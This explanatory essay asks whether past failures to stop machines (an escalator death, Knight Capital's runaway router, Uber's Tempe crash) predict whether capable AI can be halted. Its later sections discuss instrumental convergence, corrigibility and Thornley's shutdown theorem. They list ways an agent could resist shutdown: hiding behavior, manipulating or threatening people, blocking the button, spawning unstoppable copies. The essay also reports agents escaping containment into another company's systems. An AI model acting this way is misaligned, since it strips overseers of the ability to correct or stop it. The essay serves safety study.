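# Do past failures to stop automated machines predict whether capable AI can be stopped?

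## What it takes to stop a machine, and how stopping has failed

Halting a machine means stopping it while it is running, so that the harm it is causing also stops. Laws have required ways to do this for well over a century. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an American statute of 1893 that required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. The European Union's AI Act now requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Even so, automated machines have often kept running when somebody should have stopped them, because people did not notice the problem, did not decide to act, or had no working way to act. These machines were not trying to keep running, so it is hard to know how much their history reveals about stopping advanced AI.

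One of the simplest failures to stop a machine involved an escalator. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, who was 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The machinery caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his throat. Perez writes that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

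Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to the *Boston Globe* reporting that Perez cites; others went by on the staircase alongside. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* describes one man who seems to watch for a moment and then turn away. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, in the trade magazine Elevator World, reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. (The MBTA, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, runs the station.) So a few people saw that something was wrong and tried to help, and one of them phoned, but nobody used the one device that would have ended the danger at once.

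Other riders have used the emergency stop button. In June 2026, loose clothing caught in an escalator's step combs in neighboring Cambridge, but passers-by pressed the button and the person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On July 31, a woman fell on the same Davis station escalator that had caught McCluskey, and her clothing jammed too. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead of her pressed the button and she hurt only her hand. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator’s Incident Resulting in Man’s Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) quotes an MBTA spokesperson who pointed out that any member of the public may press it. The contrast with McCluskey's death in February is suggestive but slightly unfair, since local news covered his death widely from May onward and riders may well have learned from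 the coverage where the button was.

### The four steps of a halt

A halt takes four steps: someone notices the problem, someone decides to stop the machine, someone carries out the stop, and the activity actually ceases. A *halt failure* is a case in which people should have stopped a system but did so too late or not at all. One failed step is enough to cause a halt failure, so a working stop button is a weak guarantee that a machine will be stopped in time. Perez argues that lawmakers write as if a stop were a piece of equipment, when it is also a practice that depends on who may act, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

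Those steps are easy on an escalator. Anyone can recognize the hazard, nobody needs permission, and pressing the button is generally safe. But a sudden stop can injure riders, so Perez also counts wrongful activation as a failure, the opposite of not pressing the button when it is needed. Any stop carries both risks, so people who design machines or work with them have to decide how many needless stops they will accept.

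At Davis station, the failure was in deciding to stop the escalator. The two people who tugged at McCluskey had noticed him, there was a stop button, and an employee was eventually able to stop the escalator. It is less clear what the passers-by understood. Some may have thought he was drunk or not seen the cloth around his neck, in which case they had only partly noticed the problem. Perez thinks some riders were willing to intervene but did not reach for the button, and the two who pulled at McCluskey fit that reading best.

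### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, needed to stop its own machine, which was losing the firm large sums every minute. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

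Knight's order router, SMARS, took in large "parent" orders from the rest of the firm's trading platform and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares bought and stop sending child orders when the parent was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would not have stopped when a parent order was full, but this did not matter as long as nothing called it.

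In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin handling retail customers' orders on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

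At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened, the eighth server started sending child orders with nothing to cut them off. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 154 stocks and 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million a minute.

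Knight missed the problem before the market opened, but people noticed it soon afterwards. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), in the *New York Times*, reported that some Knight employees and stock exchange officials saw the flood of orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. Senior staff could also watch unexplained positions pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, although the SEC found that their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged on busy mornings. Still, the problem was plainly large. Other traders called the slow response "mystifying", according to Advanced Trading, because a firm that has just introduced new software is normally on high alert.

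The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS, its order router, in response to the router's own abnormal activity, and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without such guidance, the technology team looked for the bug while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old Power Peg code on those servers, and incoming orders triggered it there too.

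Whether Knight had a master switch all along is less clear than the *Times* headline suggests. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling that its author calls second- or third-hand, has staff first shutting off new and experimental trading algorithms, which had nothing to do with the fault, and then shutting down all trading at 10:15 with a "kill switch". That account deserves less trust than the SEC's (it has ten servers where the SEC has eight). But if it is right about 10:15, Knight could have stopped everything at 9:35 and spent forty minutes trying to avoid it. The SEC's findings fit this too, since they fault the absence of procedures and guidance more than the absence of a plug. I̶t̶

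 matters which, because a missing switch breaks the carrying out of a halt and an unused switch breaks the decision. On balance the decision looks like the main break at Knight, with the botched uninstall as a second one.

Regulation can also make trading firms hesitate to stop. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman point to a rule that obliges brokers who make a market in a stock to quote prices for it continuously, so a firm that suspects a malfunction may keep trading for fear of punishment. They describe this as a general problem, and there is no evidence that anyone at Knight was thinking of the rule that morning.

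Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its desks kept generating quotes from leftover test data as trading began on a Monday, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. The firm repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the August 2012 failure, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets. Exchanges began to build their own kill switches, an idea that came out of an SEC roundtable in October 2012, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*.

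### The Tempe crash, March 18, 2018

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act, but in Tempe, Arizona, the whole sequence took under six seconds. A test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Stopping the car only required a person or its systems to brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

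The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labeled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched back and forth between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

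At that point Uber's software paused for one second before any hard braking, a delay the company had added because it worried that the car would brake hard for false alarms. During the pause the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over, but the car did not signal to the operator that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only to prevent a collision entirely, and not merely to reduce the impact. Hard braking would not have prevented this collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

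Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled this whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain gave a similar result.

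With the automatic stops suppressed or switched off, stopping the car depended on its operator. Her job was to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began six seconds before the crash and lasted five. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

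The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, but it spent much of its report on how Uber had made that distraction likely. People are poor at monitoring automation, and research the NTSB cites found that the rarer its failures are, the worse people are at detecting them. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the autumn of 2017 the company had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber filmed its operators but rarely looked at the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company had reason to know of the risk, because in the eleven months to February 2018 it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule. It retrained nine and fired nine.

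In Tempe, the failure was in noticing the need to stop. The software detected an object early enough but did not recognize an emergency until the last moment, and the only person who could have made up for that was looking down. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, dropped the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

| | Davis station, 2026 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Tempe, 2018 |
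|---|---|---|---|
| Time in which to act | Over 20 minutes | About 45 minutes | 5.6 seconds from first detection |
| Means of stopping | Marked button, open to anyone | No procedure for halting the router | Brake pedal and wheel; Volvo's automatic braking off |
| Step that broke | Deciding | Deciding, then carrying out | Noticing |
| How it ended | Employee stopped the escalator | Knight stopped sending orders | Car struck the pedestrian |

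Having more time to stop the machine helped surprisingly little. Knight took the longest, although it had the most expert staff and the strongest motive to stop. The drawbacks of a needless stop seem to explain more, at least for the two companies. Uber gave up hard braking to avoid false alarms, and a firm in Knight's position risks a penalty if it quits the market over a glitch that turns out to be minor. There is no sign that anyone at Davis station weighed such drawbacks.

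### Why these machines count as passive

An escalator, a trading router and a self-driving car differ a good deal in sophistication, but all three are *passive automation*, meaning machines or programs that do not model their own stopping or choose actions to prevent it. This is obvious for the escalator and nearly as clear for the router. The router's malfunction got worse after the engineers intervened, but only because they had put more servers into the same faulty state, not because the router responded to the attempt to stop it.

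The car is the hard case, because its software planned, predicted what others would do, and held back the brakes for one second. But it predicted only the movement of things on the road, and its plans contained nothing about the operator ending its control. Any touch of the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel would have switched it off immediately, even during the one-second pause. Uber's engineers chose the pause in advance to guard against false alarms.

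*Shutdown resistance* is any action by a system that prevents, delays or evades its own halt, whatever the cause. It includes a program that blocks its own shutdown through a quirk of training as well as one that does so to protect a goal. None of the three machines resisted shutdown, though that does not settle whether any earlier machine or program has. *Capable AI* means an AI system that can plan and carry out long tasks with tools, and so could in principle anticipate a halt. Such a system would not necessarily resist, but that ability removes the reason for being sure that it could not.

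The three machines were also easy to locate. Knight's router ran on eight servers, but one firm owned them all, and when it stopped sending orders, only the losses remained to be settled. *Distribution* is the spread of one activity over many machines, copies, owners or countries, so that no single stop ends it. Perez places the escalator at one end of a range and AI agents (AI models that use software tools to act over many steps) at the other. He argues that the new feature of agents is their potential to act strategically against interruption, and adds that stopping them at one point may leave their activity running elsewhere.

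Views differ on how well a record made up of passive machines predicts what will happen when people try to stop capable AI. One view is that the same human and institutional failures will recur, since the same kinds of people and organizations will have to notice, decide and act. Another is that AI, unlike a passive machine, has reasons to avoid being stopped, so a stop can fail even when the people in charge do everything right. A third is that the new difficulty is that AI activity runs in too many places at once for any one person or institution to end it.

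## The view that AI will repeat the same human and institutional failures

Some people expect attempts to stop AI to go wrong for the same reasons that Knight Capital was slow to stop its router and nobody braked Uber's car in time. The writers closest to this view mostly discuss accidents and control in general, but their argument carries over to halting without much strain. Put as far as possible in their own words, it runs like this:

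1. Accidents come from whole arrangements of people, incentives and machines, and AI is no exception. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call AI safety "just as social, organizational, cultural, economic, and operational" as safety in older complex systems.
2. Organizations under pressure drift toward failure whatever they are building. However capable AI becomes, write Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, its builders "face the same structural dynamics that preceded past major technological disasters".
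3. The people whose job is to step in are badly placed to do it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the human monitor of an automated plant "has been given an impossible task".
4. The machine itself adds no comparable obstacle. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they think this takes no technical breakthrough.

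People who hold this view conclude that failures to stop an AI system will mostly happen because nobody noticed in time or nobody decided to act, and that the remedies that worked on other dangerous machines will work on AI.

The points about accidents, organizations and operators are hard to dispute, and they give good reason to expect the old failures again. They do not rule out worse failures as well. Only the claim that AI is a controllable tool does that, so the argument depends heavily on it.

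### Why the person in charge is not ready

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She began with designers who think the human operator is unreliable and try to remove him. They leave him with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice he watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

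Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An operator who once ran the plant smoothly but has since only watched it may overcorrect, making the process swing around its target. He will then struggle to tell whether the original fault or his own control is causing the swings. He also needs to understand the plant well enough to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and people develop that understanding by applying it and seeing the results. Finally, he needs to know the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

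Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company has installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

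More reliable automation therefore leaves the person who must take over less practised and less attentive. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training. The Tempe crash fits her argument closely, and Kroll and colleagues cite her in discussing it. A person supervising an AI agent is in much the same position if the agent writes and runs code faster than the person can read it, although this extends her argument well beyond control rooms.

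She advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a process can run on for several minutes without harm, a person has time to work out what is happening and stop it by hand. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

### Why organizations carry on despite the warnings

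The sociologist Charles Perrow looked at the whole system instead of the operator. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that catastrophe is bound to happen eventually in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), a normal accident differs from an ordinary breakdown in that the operators cannot make sense of the events that lead to it.

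That is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Their training had covered expected anomalies, but not this combination. When operators must decide whether to halt a system, complexity makes the real problem harder to notice, and tight coupling leaves less time to decide. Perrow's theory also implies that adding controls may not solve the problem, because each new control is another part that can interact with the rest. Williams and Yampolskiy expect that as AI components take on broader roles, people will understand the systems less and normal accidents will become more common.

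Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, tried to explain in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* why an organization would carry on for years despite the warnings in its files. Confusion in the control room does not account for this. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters would fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

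Engineers had been documenting O-ring erosion for years. Each flight that came back safely made the erosion look more acceptable, until doubters had to show that a launch was unsafe, instead of its supporters having to show that it was safe. Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization gradually accepts warning signs that have not yet led to disaster. She thought the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe because the organization kept giving them reasons to believe it.

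Calling off a launch differs slightly from halting a running machine, since the shuttle was still on the ground. But the reversed burden of proof is also a problem for running systems, because an official who must prove that a system is dangerous before switching it off will usually act too late.

### From the shuttle to the AI laboratory

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They describe four mechanisms behind normalized deviance and find all of them in *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Under production pressure, people come to see safety work as an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. Ordinary division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Regulators grow too close to the firms they oversee. Their main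 example of this last mechanism is Boeing, whose employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

On this account, the pressure in AI comes from competition between laboratories and between the United States and China. False assurance comes from good benchmark scores and from earlier models released without catastrophe. Safety teams document alarming findings but often lack the authority to change a release. The laboratories also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, as Boeing in effect certified its own aircraft.

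Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies in industries from oil and gas to healthcare, which found the same dynamics in every sector. That makes the pattern look general, but it does not give the odds of disaster either. The signs of drift they point to at AI laboratories, such as resignations by safety researchers and repeated rewriting of safety policies, would also fit companies that were learning as they went. They suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or competitors' actions, which would indicate drift, but they leave that test to future work.

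*Unsafe at any AUC* covers more ground. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of model performance. Kroll and colleagues identify six recurring errors in past disasters and argue that AI developers are repeating them. The errors sort fairly naturally by which step of stopping a system each would disrupt, though Kroll and colleagues do not group them this way.

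| Error | Earlier cases | In AI, according to Kroll and colleagues | Step of a halt most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety | Noticing |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers have no veto | Deciding |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies talk of an "AI race" and release quickly | Noticing and deciding |
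| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms | Deciding, since the news never reaches the top |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters and guard models stand in for governance | Carrying out the stop |
| Passing responsibility down | Tempe, Air France flight 447 | The "human in the loop" takes the blame | Deciding |

Silicon Valley Bank is the least familiar of these cases and perhaps the most telling. Its own risk department ran a stress test which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank carried on. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

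Besides saying that the old errors persist, Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think it draws attention away from how people, firms and software combine to cause harm. When complex software behaves unexpectedly, they say, this is "just a specific kind of surprise, not evidence of inherently new capabilities". Ordinary software has often surprised its makers, but that history cannot show that every future surprise will be of the same kind.

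### AI as a tool that people can control

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue most directly that AI will remain controllable. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it, which they expect to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They argue that dangerous uses are adopted slowly. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Failures like this slow adoption where mistakes do serious harm, and regulators can act when new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such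 as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast.

A circuit breaker is a halt planned in advance, so it supports the case that institutions can learn to stop fast machines. But it came after the crash. That delay was tolerable because the market recovered, and it would be less tolerable if an accident did lasting damage.

They restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that controlling an AI system without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems came to improve themselves. A February 2026 paper on AI agents that they co-wrote proposes measuring reliability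 separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). This fits their general view that the problem with agents is that they fail at tasks, which better engineering and measurement can fix.

*Unsafe at any AUC* and the normal-technology essay fit together well, but Bainbridge's argument is a problem for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. If that means watching reliable systems for rare failures, Bainbridge thought people could not do it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that good tools and limits on what an AI system may do would spare people most of the watching, and Bainbridge thought alarms and automatic shutdown could take over part of it. But control would then require considerable engineering, and it is less clear that it would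 be as easy as they suggest.

A July 2026 incident also challenges their claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not while they develop it. Barkett and colleagues recount, from OpenAI's own report, that agents OpenAI was still evaluating escaped containment and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. This one incident shows that harm can occur before the slow stage of adoption, which the argument relies on for time to adapt, but it does not show that control is infeasible. *AI is not normal technology* disputes the reasoning, arguing that gradual impact does not make a technology continuous with earlier ones.

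### What the view predicts, and which remedies it recommends

If the view is right, most failures to halt AI will happen because people did not notice the problem or did not decide to act, and when somebody does order a stop, the system will stop. The organization running the AI should also matter more than the model. A firm that holds regular drills and has made clear who can order a stop should halt the same AI system sooner than a firm that has done neither. The clearest evidence against the view would be a case where a well-prepared organization noticed the problem in time and ordered a stop, but something the AI system did made the stop fail.

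The best evidence that the familiar remedies work comes from studies of *high-reliability organizations*, which run dangerous technology for long periods without major accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, partly in reaction to Perrow's claim that catastrophe was inevitable. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied their findings to AI. High-reliability organizations study near misses and treat a long period without failure as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek out competing interpretations of events, keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing, and practise improvising. They let any team member raise an alarm and halt operations.

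Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot meet this standard. His example was police face recognition. At 15 public events, the South Wales force's system picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. He argued that a careful office could check every alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera with face recognition could not do so in a gunfight. He also suggested that AI systems monitor their human teams for overconfidence and inattention, and be able to halt operations when they detect either.

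Researchers have since kept the ideal but grown warier about how to reach it. Kroll and colleagues endorse much high-reliability practice but warn that a company cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. They argue that being allowed to raise a concern is of little use unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. At Davis station, for example, anyone was allowed to press the button. Their favorite example comes from the engineers who keep large internet services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and when a service exceeds that "error budget", delaying new launches becomes the accepted response. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so triggers a formal review. Much of the decision to stop is therefore made before anyone is under pressure, though delaying a launch is much easier than shutting down a profitable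 service that is already running.

Barkett and colleagues want people outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship an AI system to have the authority to halt its release, and they want safety objections answered in writing. They also call for outside investigators modeled on the NTSB and for anonymous, no-fault incident reports like those in aviation. Above all, they want to return the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a system is safe before it moves to the next stage of release.

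These remedies have a decent record elsewhere. According to an account that Dietterich cites, the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The Navy also runs SUBSAFE, a quality program for submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues write that the only submarine under the program lost in an accident was the *Scorpion*, after the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to get it back to sea.

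Still, researchers who study organizations with good records learn that reliability is possible, but they learn less about whether a hurried young company could achieve it. Even good organizations can suffer from "practical drift", the subject of research that Williams and Yampolskiy describe. Staff gradually depart from written procedure because their own way is quicker, and when an emergency demands close coordination, they no longer know how to provide it. Drills can slow the drift, but stricter scripts may not. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and good design only work because people adapt them to circumstances, so a company that tries to stop its staff from ever varying their work may lose the adaptability it needs in an unfamiliar crisis.

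### Whether the machine's own conduct matters

Even if organizational failure explains all these disasters, the machine's conduct could still matter. None of the disasters that Barkett and Kroll rely on involved a machine that planned its way around the people in charge, so we cannot tell from them how much difference that would make. Organizational failure would stand out as their common cause even if a planning machine were far harder to stop.

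Barkett and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to illustrate false assurance, and OpenAI may well have trusted its containment too much. But the agents also got out by finding several security weaknesses and combining them, which a part such as an O-ring cannot do. A full explanation has to cover both any misplaced trust and what the agents did, and the sociology of organizations covers only the trust.

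The best reply is that the machine's conduct matters only where an organization lets it. An agent can use only the access, credentials and time that people gave it or failed to deny it. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about human error when they write that bad decisions lead to accidents "only when the system's structure allows". On this view, a company that controls an agent's network connection can cut it whatever the agent is planning. A company that does not notice a problem or cannot decide what to do will fail whether or not the system cooperates, so better organization helps in both cases.

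That is a strong reason to adopt the remedies, but a weaker reason to think they will be enough. Somebody could nearly always have built a better barrier, so almost any accident counts as organizational in this sense, and a theory that fits every outcome can't predict which step of a halt will fail. The barriers may also have to stop an agent that looks for gaps in them. Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, with shifting holes that let an accident through when they happen to line up. Kroll and colleagues already reject this picture for older systems because it treats failure as random, and it would fit an agent that searches for the holes even less well. Extra layers help a great deal against bad luck but much less against a search, and staff who have drilled on past faults may be watching the wrong places. Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems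 should fail in obvious ways would also be harder to follow, because a designer who installed alarms would have to make sure the agent did not switch them off.

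## The view that AI adds a system with reasons to avoid being stopped

An agent would look for gaps in its barriers only if it had a reason to. People who hold the second view think almost any goal gives it one, because a system cannot finish its job once it is switched off. They can accept everything Perrow and Vaughan wrote about organizations and still expect AI systems to resist being stopped. The case for this view began as theory, with a few informal arguments and theorems.

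### Why almost any goal favors staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to develop "drives", including drives to improve itself, protect its goals from change, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, so he allowed that they might be able to do so.

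The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in 2012. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot would have a reason to avoid being stopped if it were good at working out what would keep the coffee from arriving, even if it had no fear of death or programmed instinct to survive.

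This would not apply to every clever program. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent them if it did, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. The same was true of the escalator, the trading router and Uber's car, which is why accounts of those failures are almost entirely about people. Once a system can anticipate being stopped and interfere, the outcome also depends on what the system wants. Thornley uses "wants" and "knows" as shorthand for acting as if the system wanted or knew something, and the arguments below assume nothing more.

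### What a stoppable system would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what a powerful system would be like if it had no incentive to resist correction. They called such a system *corrigible*, meaning that it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and they set four minimum conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
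2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

Most machines never face the last three. Programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues think the problem begins only when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider alternatives to shutting down.

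Thornley lists many of these alternatives, and they cover all four steps of a halt. An agent could hide behavior that it predicts people would dislike, so that nobody notices the problem. It could use misleading arguments, promises or threats to influence people's decision about whether to stop it. It could block the button or build a decoy, so that the stop is never carried out, or make versions of itself that do not respond to the button, so that the activity continues. A halt failure that a system caused might therefore look like an ordinary one. An investigator who found that the staff had missed a warning would also need to ask whether the system had hidden it.

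### Thornley's theorem

Thornley tried to pin down when an agent would interfere with its own shutdown. He imagines an agent that can do one of three things about its shutdown button: leave it alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed. He then makes six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent's ranking of two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
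2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to choose or get next.
3. It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
4. If it ranks two outcomes equally, it does not mind probability shifting from one to the other.
5. Its rankings are consistent, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
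6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

From these he proves that an agent will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where nobody presses it, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome where somebody does.

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 2. The probability that somebody presses the shutdown button is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it interferes.

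- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- Interfering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

So the agent interferes. The theorem depends only on which outcome the agent prefers, not on these particular numbers. If finishing were worth 2.1, interfering would be worth 2.09 and not interfering 2.05, so the agent would still interfere.

The agent would tamper for such a tiny gain because the third assumption and the way Thornley sets up the choice mean that it loses nothing by tampering. If it lost more than 3.2 by tampering in the original example, it would leave the button alone. The loss could be time and computing power, or it could come from an aversion to tampering that the agent had learned in training. Much of the dispute about the theorem is therefore about whether developers can make the loss large enough to deter tampering, and whether they could know that they had.

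### Could the agent simply not mind?

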